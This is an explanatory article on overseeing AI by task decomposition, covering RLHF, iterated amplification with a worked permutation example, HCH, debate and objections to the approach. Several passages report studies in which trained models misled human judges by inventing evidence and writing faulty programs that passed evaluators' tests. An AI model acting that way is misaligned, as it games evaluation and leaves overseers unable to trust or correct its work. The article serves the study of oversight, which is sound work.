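# Overseeing AI by task decomposition: how the right decomposition is found and how splitting changes the range of answers

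## Why split a task in order to judge it

Task decomposition is a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for a person to judge as a whole. A person or a model divides the work into smaller questions, collects the answers, and uses them to judge the whole. Developers can use that judgment to train the system or to decide whether to rely on its work. The approach took shape in a group of 2018 proposals from OpenAI and DeepMind. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes it as a core strategy for overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors.

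### Training on demonstrations and comparisons

Training a model requires a training signal, a measure of how well the model has done that the training procedure can use to improve it. Sometimes a program can compute the signal. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives two examples, scoring a game of Go and checking that a list of numbers is in order. Most useful tasks have no such test, so people supply the signal. They either do the task themselves for the model to imitate (a demonstration) or pick the best of several outputs (a comparison).

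Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used both in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and first trained the language model on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts with example answers. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on a dataset of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Finally, the language model answered further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT was more than a hundred times smaller.

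Demonstrations and comparisons both limit what a model can learn. A model that imitates demonstrations learns to do roughly what the demonstrator can do, though imitation can smooth out a person's random mistakes (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018, *AI safety via debate*). Comparisons can take a model further, because people can often recognise good work that they could not produce. For example, anyone can see whether a robot has done a backflip, even though hardly anyone could control its joints to make it do one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. If the evaluation is too hard for the judge, the reward model still learns what wins approval, and training still pushes the language model towards it, whether or not the work is good.

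Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much human approval can rise without a matching rise in correctness. They trained models to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 words and to solve programming problems. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after the RLHF stage, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that the judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering set-up and by 18.3 points in programming. After training, the models cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests.

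The models in that experiment were small and the deadlines were tight. For programming, the reward also only approximated the evaluators' approval. A program had to pass the two simplest tests, which is close to what the evaluators tended to check. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a present-day system. Still, an ordinary reward was enough to produce a misleading model, even though the researchers never set out to train one.

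More recent evidence suggests that judges are struggling to keep up. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 safety-related questions to people and to models. Panels of three raters were right on 62.5% of them, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The team had chosen tasks that models find hard, so these scores do not describe everyday use, but even on these tasks people had no overall advantage. Visible features such as length may also sway judges. In the human comparisons reported in *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Some of those votes were probably sound, since a longer answer is often more complete, but we cannot tell which from the votes alone.

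*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that has no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding more judges to such a task helps little if the judges all share the same blind spot.

### Two designs for a transit system

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe some tasks as "beyond human scale": one person can neither perform them nor take in enough information to judge the result. An appendix works through an example, the comparison of two designs for a city's public transit system. A developer could train a model to imitate human verdicts on such designs, but those verdicts may be far from the best possible. The developer could also train it on how real transit systems turned out,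 but each new data point would take ten years to arrive. Christiano and colleagues split the comparison instead. Two levels of their outline, in shortened form, look like this:

- Which design is more useful?
  - Which needs does each design serve well or badly?
  - How many passengers can each carry, and how many are likely to use it?
  - How do the two compare on reliability, speed and waiting times?
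- Which design costs less overall?
  - What are the non-financial costs, such as disruption during construction?
  - What will construction cost?
  - What will maintenance cost over the years?
  - How should the city weigh costs now against costs later?
- What risks or problems does each design carry?

An outline of this kind is a *decomposition*, or split. It divides a task into subtasks whose answers help someone do or judge the whole. Subtasks can have subtasks of their own. For instance, the question on reliability leads to one about how common delays will be, which is a *leaf task* if someone answers it directly instead of splitting it further. *Recomposition* means combining the answers on delays, routes and costs to answer the original question. The *overseer* is the person, with or without help from models, whose judgement supplies the verdict or the training signal. Here that might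 be a city planner with several AI assistants.

Task decomposition belongs to *scalable oversight*, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. BlueDot, which runs a course on AI alignment, notes that the field has no clear consensus on what the term includes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) call for supervision that stays effective after models reach roughly human ability. They propose testing candidate methods with non-experts on tasks where experts can check the result.

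According to OpenAI, the approach requires that people can identify the smaller components of any piece of a task and can do the smallest pieces themselves. In its network security example, a person splits the problem of defending a set of servers and routers into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest pieces are jobs such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The question about interaction is easy to leave out, and without it the overseer could approve a network that is still vulnerable to a combination of attacks.

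In the transit case, the overseer still has a choice to make after every subquestion is answered. If one design is cheaper and the other serves the outer districts better, further facts will not settle which to choose. As Christiano and colleagues point out, the overseer has to decide how to weigh one benefit against another and which risks are acceptable. Value judgements also enter lower down. Under the question on present and later costs, the outline lists interest rates next to "our intrinsic time preferences", which an economist cannot look up. An overseer who delegates the whole cost branch to a model therefore also delegates a decision about values.

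There is also no outside measure of which transit design is better to check the result against, so the way the overseer divides the question and combines the answers largely defines what "better" means. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and hope that a model will learn the value judgements while it learns the analysis.

Christiano and colleagues require only that the answers to the subquestions help a little, even if the split is inefficient, since a model that has seen them should then do better than one that has not. For cases where people judge the parts, Bowkis and colleagues are stricter and require each subtask to be easier to judge correctly than the main task. They consider it an open question how far safety research meets this condition. A forecast of passenger numbers decades ahead might well fail it.

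In *amplification*, the overseer answers a question with the help of several copies of the current model. One copy assesses the usefulness of the two designs, another their costs and another their risks. *Distillation* then trains a model to give the overseer's assisted answers directly, without the subquestions. Repeating the two steps is called *iterated amplification*, which Christiano and colleagues tried on small algorithmic tasks. They discard the split once training ends, and the finished model may reach its answers in quite a different way.

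### Doing, judging and training

People split tasks for different purposes, and a split that serves one purpose can fail another. The most familiar purpose is to get the task done. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) studies AI agents that hand subtasks to new copies of themselves and combine the results, for example when planning a trip. In the transit case, such an agent would write the comparison itself. As long as the user can check the final product, a poor split mostly wastes time and computing power.

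Splitting a task can also help someone judge an existing answer. If a model has recommended the cheaper transit design, the overseer can check its construction estimate separately from its passenger forecast. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes a selective version, in which the model handles the subtasks where its confidence is high and people handle the rest. Shi and colleagues adapted a method of this kind, with Google's Gemini writing the subtasks. The rater panels were 62.5% accurate without help and 64.5% accurate with it. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with help, so they corrected fewer of the errors that oversight is meant to catch.

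Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not isolate the effect of the assistance. The raters also had little to do. On one dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtask answers, and the raters mostly reviewed its work. The result is evidence against letting one model write both the questions and most of the answers, but it is weaker evidence about splitting tasks in general.

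Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, split the task of summarising a novel to produce training data. A fixed rule cut each novel into chunks. A model summarised the chunks and then summarised the summaries, and human labellers wrote or compared summaries at individual steps without reading the whole book. Having them read entire novels would have cost more than 50 times as much per data point. The finished summaries were plausible, and for about 5% of books they matched the quality of human-written ones, but they often left out important details or missed the wider context.

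Leaving something out of an evaluation does more harm when the verdicts are used to train a model. Leike and colleagues warn that the split has to be exhaustive, because a model in training may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. If no subquestion about the transit designs covers noise, a planner who compares them once may think of it anyway, but a model trained on thousands of such verdicts could learn to propose designs that are cheap and very loud.

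Two related proposals also rely on subquestions. Leike and colleagues introduced recursive reward modelling, in which models from earlier rounds help the user evaluate the next one. If the new model writes fantasy novels, the helpers might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for competing answers before a human judge. Each reply contests a particular point, so the judge follows only one line through the tree of possible arguments.

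### Two open questions

All of these methods need a good split, and it is unclear who knows what that is. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) explains that when agents delegate to copies of themselves, rewarding an agent for solving its subtasks does not show whether they were the right subtasks to create. Wu and colleagues leave open how many natural tasks can be split in this way. And the transit outline does not list what it omits, so an overseer could read all of it and miss the gaps.

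The other question is how splitting a task changes the range of answers. If a model answers the undivided transit question many times, it may recommend one design in some runs and the rival design in others, for different reasons. A fixed list of subquestions could narrow that range, because every run would address the same considerations. But it could also widen the range, because the answer to each subquestion could vary from run to run.

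## How one round of amplification produces training data

A planner who works through the transit outline once produces one verdict. A model needs many verdicts to learn from, on questions of every size, and no team of planners could write them all. In the method Christiano and colleagues published in 2018, people supply only examples of how to split a question and combine the answers, and models then produce most of the training data.

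### The expert, the model and the predictor

The algorithm starts with an expert, H, and a model in training, X. Amplifyᴴ(X) stands for the two working together, with H free to call on several copies of X. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion Q₁ that would help. A copy of X answers it, which gives A₁. H then asks Q₂, and can choose it in the light of A₁. After k subquestions, a number that the designers fix in advance, H gives an answer A to the original question. The program saves the whole exchange as a transcript:

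(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

Involving H in every exchange would take too much of the expert's time, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to imitate H. It learns from the transcripts to predict which subquestions H would ask and what final answer H would give. They expect H′ to need much less data than a model that learns whole tasks, because it only has to split questions and combine answers.

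Four processes run in parallel:

1. The program draws a question, H answers it with help from X, and the program stores the transcript.
2. H′ trains on the stored transcripts.
3. The program draws more questions, H′ answers them with help from X, and the program stores each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on these pairs by supervised learning, which adjusts the model until it tends to give the stored answer when it receives the question.

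Amplification takes place whenever H or H′ answers a question with X's help, and the training of X is the distillation step.

At the start, X answers at random, so its help is worthless. But H can answer some very simple questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. H′ has to keep training throughout, because H responds differently to a competent assistant than to one that produces nonsense. OpenAI describes this progress as a series of stages, starting with the smallest subtasks, though in the program itself the stages overlap and the questions that can be answered get harder as X improves.

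H does not need to see all the material a question is about. For example, H could split a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document after looking at only a few passages. In the 2018 experiments, H gets its facts by asking *primitive questions*, which are answered correctly and immediately and never go to X. But X receives all the facts about each problem, such as the complete list of moves in a permutation.

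AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned in a similar way. A slow search found better moves than the neural network would have picked alone, and the network then trained to predict the results of the search. But AlphaZero could also learn from who won each game, which the rules determine, whereas iterated amplification has no such outside standard, as the transit comparison showed.

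### Applying a permutation 13 times

One of the 2018 tasks is small enough to work by hand. A *permutation* rearranges a set of items. For example, people in eight numbered seats could change seats by the rule 1→4, 2→8, 3→5, 4→7, 5→6, 6→1, 7→2 and 8→3. The person in seat 1 moves to seat 4, written σ(1) = 4, and σ¹³(1) is the seat that person reaches after 13 moves.

Christiano and colleagues gave H two rules for splitting such questions, one for even numbers of moves and one for odd numbers (k here counts moves, not subquestions):

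σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Thirteen is twice six plus one. H therefore needs to know where six moves lead from seat 1, where six more lead from there, and where one last move leads. Splitting the questions about six moves in the same way gives this tree:

- σ¹³(1) = 3
  - σ⁶(1) = 5
    - σ³(1) = 2
    - σ³(2) = 5
  - σ⁶(5) = 8
    - σ³(5) = 4
    - σ³(4) = 8
  - σ(8) = 3

Each question about three moves takes three lookups, so the full tree contains 13 lookups, the same number as following the person from seat to seat. But H uses only the top level to answer the question about 13 moves. X gives 5 for σ⁶(1) and 8 for σ⁶(5), and H looks up σ(8), which is 3. The transcript is (σ¹³(1), σ⁶(1), 5, σ⁶(5), 8, σ(8), 3, 3), of which X later trains only on the question σ¹³(1) and the answer 3.

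X can supply the answers about six moves because it learned them earlier, also from a single level of splitting. H can answer questions about two or three moves with lookups alone, and X learns those first. H can then use X's answers to handle questions about four to seven moves, and later eight to fifteen, which includes 13. After the range doubles twice more, it reaches 63 moves, the largest number in the experiment. For a 63-move question, H needs only two answers from X and one lookup, whereas the full tree would take 63 lookups.

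The same example shows how a wrong answer gets into the training data. Suppose X is not yet reliable at six moves and gives 7 for σ⁶(1), where the right answer is 5. H then asks for σ⁶(7), and X correctly answers 1. H looks up σ(1) and records 4 as the final answer. That answer is wrong, but every step after the first was correct and H had no reason to suspect an error.

The program trains on each pair about ten times and then removes it, so answers from a better version of X soon replace the bad ones from early in training. X was still always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. At each new depth, that system was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from X at once.

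*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) describes a related loop that doesn't split problems. The researchers trained a small model on additions of up to 16 digits, with the digits written in reverse order. In each round the model answered problems one digit longer and then trained on its own answers, and it eventually reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits. On multiplication and mazes, errors built up and the method failed until the researchers filtered out suspect answers, for example by majority vote. The loop depends on the model already getting many of the slightly harder problems right unaided, whereas in amplification H helps the model by splitting them.

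### Five tasks with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the algorithm on five tasks that ordinary programs can solve, so they could check every answer, but they never gave X the true answers to the full questions. They replaced the human expert with a hand-written program that splits each question by fixed rules. OpenAI left using a person for later, saying it would have introduced complications.

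| Task | What X has to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after up to 63 moves | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a long chain of definitions | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label on the group of connected points that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The number of steps between two points in a network of one-way links | 24,000 |
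| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern | 10,000 |

The splits vary a lot from task to task. In wildcard search, H fills the first blank in the pattern with a 0, then with a 1, and adds the two results. Each blank doubles the number of cases, so a pattern with six blanks covers 64 inputs.

In the shortest-path task, H sometimes asks X the same question H is trying to answer. To find the first step of a route, H asks X for a first step. H then gets an alternative, either from X or by picking a neighbouring point at random, and checks that both points are one step away. If they are, H asks X how far each is from the destination and keeps the one that appears closer. This split would never end if it were expanded in full, because every copy would ask the same question again. It works in training because H only has to improve a little on X's current answer.

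Each task began at size 8, such as a permutation of eight items, and grew to size 64. The program raised the size whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from the amplified system, so X could reach that threshold without being right 85% of the time.

For comparison, the team trained the same kind of model on the true answers. Iterated amplification learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. This met the researchers' goal of coming close to training on true answers without using those answers. They did not expect the method to do better.

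Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. This reduced the expert's work, but X still trained on an enormous number of pairs, which H′ and earlier versions of X produced. Producing them roughly doubled the computation for each question. Generating one answer took between three and ten calls to both X and H′, about as much computation as training on the resulting pair ten times. The team generated the data on a separate machine while X trained, so the whole process took no longer.

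The result matters because X was learning from a target that changed as X changed, so training could easily have gone in circles or collapsed. The team generated answers with an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one because early experiments suggested this was more stable.

### What the experiments left untested

Because a hand-written program stood in for H, the experiments could not test whether people can split tasks that matter, or whether a model could learn the untidy splits people would produce. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They expect that learning to split will usually be easier than learning the whole task, but they also expect realistic tasks to need many more examples than these did. H′ might have to be a capable language model just to imitate the expert.

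The lookups were also unusually reliable, since H always got the correct answer when asking where one seat leads. A planner forecasting how many people will use a bus route in 20 years has no source this reliable, and an error in the forecast would pass up to the answers that depend on it, like the wrong answer about six moves.

X can help only with questions of a kind it has trained on, so the training set has to include every subquestion that H might ask, as well as the questions that people care about. For permutations, the team arranged this by hand, giving each of the five levels of difficulty the same share of questions. If they had drawn the number of moves evenly from 2 to 63, more than half the questions would have fallen in the hardest level, from 32 to 63 moves. Only about 3% would have asked about two or three moves, where learning has to begin.

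For a real task, the system's designers would have to do this job. In the transit example, they would have to foresee that H will ask about interest rates, construction delays and how much the city values the present over the future. If they forget one of these topics, X won't be trained on it, and H may receive a confident but useless answer.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out two further limits. Christiano's team trained a fresh model for every task, and each split produced smaller versions of the same kind of problem, as when a question about 13 moves leads to questions about six moves. But a question about transit leads to questions about engineering, finance and travel habits, so one model would have to learn many kinds of split.

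### What the finished model keeps

Christiano and colleagues see an advantage in discarding the tree after training, because solving a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. During training, X can learn shortcuts that H never used.

Later work on permutations gives an idea of what such shortcuts look like. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the final order of a set of objects after a series of rearrangements. They examined the models' internal calculations and found two methods. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on, which is quite close to the doubling rule H uses. Others first worked out whether the whole series amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, and used that to rule out some final orders. None appeared to go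 through the series one step at a time.

Which method a model learned was largely a matter of chance, and it sometimes greatly affected accuracy on long series. These models were trained on true answers rather than amplified ones, so the study does not show what Christiano's models did internally. It does show that models trained on the same kind of problem can learn different methods with different weaknesses. An overseer can therefore check every branch of the tree without checking how the finished model reaches its answers.

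Distillation can also fail because the task is too hard to do in one step. Evans and colleagues use multiplication as an example. A person can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep going until only simple sums remain. A small neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in a single step, even from correct answers. More generally, the number of calls in a full tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and one call to a model may not be able to replace them all.

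The type of network matters too. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested models on permutation problems written as computer code. Transformers, the type of network that Christiano's team used, still failed. Some recurrent networks, which carry a running record from one step to the next, did very well. This is partly why the 2018 comparison with supervised learning was useful, since it confirmed that X could learn the five tasks at all.

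An imperfect distillation may still be good enough. AlphaZero's network does not play perfect chess, but it plays far better than it would without training on the search. Evans and colleagues also suggest letting the trained model answer easy questions directly and still split hard ones into subquestions. This uses more computing power for each hard question.

*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent method that uses subquestions in training and then removes them. When a model fails to solve a problem, a second model supplies subquestions as hints. The first model then trains to produce the solution without the hints. The method uses a dataset of known answers, so it does not help with tasks like the transit comparison, where nobody knows the correct answer.

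### Humans Consulting HCH

If every stage of training worked perfectly, X would first learn to answer as H does alone, then as H does with assistants who answer as H would alone, and then as H does with assistants who have assistants of their own. Each stage would add a level to an imaginary organisation of copies of H.

*HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is that organisation with no limit on its depth. It is an idealised tree of people, each of whom can put subquestions to further copies of the same tree. Paul Christiano introduces it in *Humans consulting HCH* with the example of Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answers Hugh would give if he had such a machine himself.

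Nobody could build HCH by hiring people. If each person asked ten subquestions, a tree with only five levels below the top would need 111,111 people to answer one question. Training cannot reach HCH exactly either. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a practical version can be defined as a sequence with a new training process for each step, and reaching the limit would take infinitely many steps. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds that the model would have to predict perfectly on every possible input, which would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time.

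HCH is useful because it separates two ways the method can go wrong. In the permutation task, the full tree always gives the right answer, so any mistake by the finished model comes from training. In the transit case, the tree might give bad advice, perhaps because everyone in it forgets to ask about noise. Better training would then only make X copy the bad advice more faithfully. Hubinger therefore expects the safety of HCH to depend heavily on which people are in the tree and how they answer.

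### Imitation and reward

In the 2018 experiments, X learned by imitation. H′ produced an answer with X's help, and X trained to give the same answer. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications will use a reward instead. X would propose an answer, the amplified overseer would score it, and X would train to earn higher scores. In the transit example, the planner and several assistants would write a comparison of the designs for X to copy under imitation, but would grade X's own comparison under a reward.

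Like comparisons in ordinary training, a reward lets X go beyond what the overseer could have written. For example, X might find a cheaper route layout that no planner had considered. Hubinger thinks this could make the resulting system more capable than HCH. But he warns that X might learn to produce ideas that sound convincing but are worthless, and that it could take a long time for anyone to find out. Wen and colleagues saw an example of this danger when they trained models on the approval of unassisted human judges, and the models learned to invent supporting evidence. Subquestions could protect an amplified judge only if they covered the points that X misrepresents.

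Training with a reward instead of imitation also changes what the process approximates. In the ideal tree for imitation, every answer comes from a person. Hubinger shows that with a reward, the tree alternates between people and models trying to win approval, and it is much harder to say anything reassuring about what such a tree would do.

He mentions one way to recover HCH while still using a reward. The overseer decides on an answer before seeing X's, and the reward measures how close the two are. This removes the incentive to be persuasive, but it also removes the main reason for using a reward, since X would lose points for a better answer than the overseer's.

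## Deciding whether a task can be split

The hand-written program in the 2018 experiments could always split a question. Nobody has such a program for comparing transit systems, so a designer first has to decide whether a good split exists. People who disagree about this are often thinking of different parts of the assumption that a task can be split.

### Four claims in one assumption

The *decomposer* is whoever or whatever writes the split: a person, a fixed rule or a model. Anyone who assumes that a correct decomposition is available is making four claims:

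- A suitable tree exists, so the work really does divide into smaller pieces.
- The decomposer can find the tree without first solving the task.
- The overseer is competent to answer or check every leaf.
- The answers to the leaves are enough to settle the original question.

Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

Some tasks can't be split into subtasks. Suppose a bilingual editor has to say whether a joke is still funny in French. The editor knows at once, but can't break that judgement into smaller ones because they can't see how they reached it. This is a serious problem for an overseer who speaks no French and hoped to reach the same verdict in small steps.

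In other cases a tree exists but is as hard to find as the answer. One example is the question of whether 8,051 has a factor between 50 and 90. Multiplying 83 by 97 gives 8,051, which shows that it does, and the multiplication splits into easy steps, 83 × 100 minus 83 × 3. But nobody could write down that multiplication without already knowing the factor. For a number this small, a decomposer could try everything from 51 to 89. For a number with hundreds of digits, the list of candidates could be too long for any computer.

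Christiano and colleagues argue that splitting a task is "strictly easier" than solving it without help. That is plausible for the transit outline, which a planner could write before knowing which design is better. In the factor example, however, the split contains the answer, so finding the split means solving the task. Splitting is easier when an overseer is checking finished work, because a system that has found the factors can supply them.

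The leaves can also be too hard, because a split often reduces the amount of work in each piece but not the skill it requires. Suppose an overseer who reads no Japanese has to check the English translation of a Japanese contract. The obvious split is to compare the two versions clause by clause. If each clause stands on its own and every one is right, the translation is right. But the overseer can't judge even one clause, and cutting the clauses into sentences would make the pieces shorter but no easier to judge.

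Finally, the answers to the smaller questions may not settle the original one. An auditor can check every sentence of a company's annual report and find them all true, but the report can still mislead investors if it leaves out a lawsuit that could bankrupt the company.

The transit outline meets the first two conditions, but its passenger forecast may fail the third. The published outline ends in an ellipsis, so we can't tell from it whether the answers would be enough.

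### A little help and a complete split

How a project will use the answers determines how many of the four claims it needs. For training, Christiano and colleagues require very little. If ten copies of the model working together do "10% better" than one copy alone, the result is still useful to learn from. The leaf answers don't have to determine the final answer, because a final copy of the model reads them and uses its own judgement to fill any gaps. Some leaf answers can be wrong, as long as they help on average.

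Suppose a model picks the better transit design in 70 cases out of 100, and subquestions raise this to 77. The assisted answers are a better training signal than the unassisted ones. But a city about to build one of the designs needs to know whether its own case is among the remaining 23, and it can't learn that from the average gain.

The overseer can trust a single verdict only if the split leaves out nothing that could change it. For a transit system, the split can omit a question about the colour of the trains, but probably not one about flood risk. Checking the listed answers more carefully doesn't make up for a missing question. In the permutation task, the two halves and the odd step are mathematically guaranteed to make up the whole journey, but there is no such guarantee for a transit system or an annual report.

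An average gain can also hide a loss where it matters most, as when the raters in Shi and colleagues' study caught fewer of Gemini's mistakes with its help. Such a loss can grow over rounds of training. A reward that ignores noise may do no harm until the model learns that reducing noise costs money and earns no reward, so subquestions that help in early rounds may do harm later.

### Whether small gains add up

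Even if every round of amplification helps, the improvement may stop well short of what a task needs. Take a model that scores 100 on some scale of ability. If each round adds 10% to the current score, the score more than doubles in eight rounds and goes on growing. Now suppose the first round adds 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. After n rounds the score is

120 − 20/2ⁿ

Every round still helps, but the score never reaches 120. If judging transit systems requires a score of 150, no number of rounds will be enough. Distillation usually loses some accuracy, so progress stops once that loss matches the gain from amplification.

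Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar ceiling in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagines a neural network for Go whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. Someone trains a second network to jump to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs it for another 200, and repeats the process. If the original network would never become excellent however long it ran, this shortcut won't make it excellent either. The process also has no outside measure, such as the results of games, of whether the network is improving.

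In his replies alongside the objections, Christiano agrees that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He doesn't consider this a serious limit, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person has only a short time. Yudkowsky answers that the method then depends on how capable its starting material would be in the limit.

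The *universality threshold* is the level of ability above which this process could in principle solve any task. Below it, extra copies and rounds eventually stop helping. Researchers describe getting stuck more formally as an *obstruction*, a division of all possible ways of answering questions into a low group and a high group. No member of the low group can match any member of the high group, even with help from copies of itself, so a process that starts in the low group stays there.

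Nobody knows whether people are above the threshold. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course session on task decomposition, suggests that the threshold might lie somewhere between an average person and Einstein. In its thought experiment, someone who knows no theoretical physics has to answer a question about supersymmetry with the help of 100 assistants, each with an average person's knowledge and 15 minutes to work. If each assistant has 100 assistants too, 10,100 people work a total of 2,525 hours. A physics student might spend longer than that learning the subject, and each hour of the student's work builds on the earlier ones. The assistants would have to write down everything worth keeping in a form that others could understand within 15 minutes.

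The summary's main evidence in favour is the Moon landings, which no one could have managed alone. But the engineers had trained for years and could talk to each other, so this is weak evidence about strangers working for a quarter of an hour. The evidence against includes the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large team of amateurs coordinated by strong players. This is also weak evidence, because the team voted on each move, which pools people's judgements without splitting the problem.

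People are certainly universal in the narrow sense that, with enough time and paper, clerks who follow written rules can carry out any computation that a computer can. Someone still has to write the rules, and the clerks don't need to understand what they are computing.

Yudkowsky thinks this defeats the purpose of the method. He uses the term "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for a large organisation in which nobody sees the whole. The term refers to John Searle's thought experiment about a person who speaks no Chinese but produces good Chinese replies by following rules. Its members' good intentions would not make such an organisation's output good, because none of them would know what the output was for.

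Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argues that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation (searching for whatever scores best by some measure). He hopes to start with weak agents that do none of the harmful kinds, and to combine them without introducing any. He accepts that if a tree of well-meaning people carried out a dangerous search, the method would have failed. An overseer therefore has to understand why the answers to the subquestions support the conclusion, even if the tree could produce the right answer without that understanding.

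### Intuition, sequence and insight

The most common objection to splitting tasks is that much of what people know took them years to learn and can't be broken into steps. For example, someone halfway through a mathematics textbook has solved dozens of easier problems and has a feel for which methods work. A group of people with 15 minutes each would have to replace that feel with explicit notes.

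In Yudkowsky's harder version, each agent works for at most one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by the evening. He asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without calculating all of it. He chose this method because it has no everyday analogy that someone without calculus could use. He worries that the system could do it only as the clerks would, by running a program that none of the agents understood.

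In reply, Christiano proposes running the experiment. He suspects such systems could do things that look even harder to him, but first wants to agree on which tasks would count. He sees the dispute as being about how far thinking can be divided, and hopes simple tests will settle it.

Another possible reply is to split such tasks anyway and accept worse results. If no translator sees a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the system is left looking up words in a dictionary. The hope is that it can still learn from outside sources, including expert translators, without relying on anyone's unexplained intuition. This again raises the universality question of whether the system would remain capable enough.

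Current language models weaken one part of the objection. Each copy of such a model has already been trained on years' worth of textbooks, so it doesn't need to learn calculus in a day. But an overseer who hasn't learned the same concepts can't check a leaf that depends on them. The tree might then be able to do the work without helping the overseer judge it.

Another objection is that some tasks have steps that must be done in order. *AGISF Week 4* gives the example of sorting a list of n items, which takes at least log n sequential steps however many people help. For a million items that is about 20 steps, which is hardly an obstacle. A long proof or a large program may be harder to split, because each part depends on the exact result of the one before it.

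Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies of X can work one after another, so 50 copies could handle a task with 50 dependent steps. This removes the objection in principle, but each copy then has to learn what it needs from the previous copy's notes.

The third difficulty is seeing how to divide the problem. EleutherAI, a research group, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, where the right split is to work from the inside out. The prompt included ten examples that showed the model how to do this. On the simplest problems, it got 66% right when it wrote out the steps and 15% when it answered immediately. On the most deeply nested problems, the figures were 17% and under 2%. Adding blank spaces instead of the steps, to give the model as much room for computation, did not help.

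EleutherAI also gave GPT-3 word problems from the MathQA dataset, where it first had to work out which calculation to do. Each problem had five possible answers, so guessing would get 20% right. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, whether or not the prompt included worked solutions. EleutherAI suspected that this was partly because the worked solutions left out how to get from the story to the calculation. But the dataset was also full of errors, and the individual steps were harder than in the arithmetic test. GPT-3 is also far behind current models, so the scores only illustrate the difference between following a split and finding one.

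### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ought, a non-profit, set out to test *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done through many small and mostly independent pieces of work. Ought (2018) describes Relay, an exploratory project on how people divide up a problem when the software doesn't require a tree of questions.

The players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, which require both mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, and then someone who had not seen the work took over. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical puzzle. In ten minutes, a newcomer might only have time to read the puzzle and the notes.

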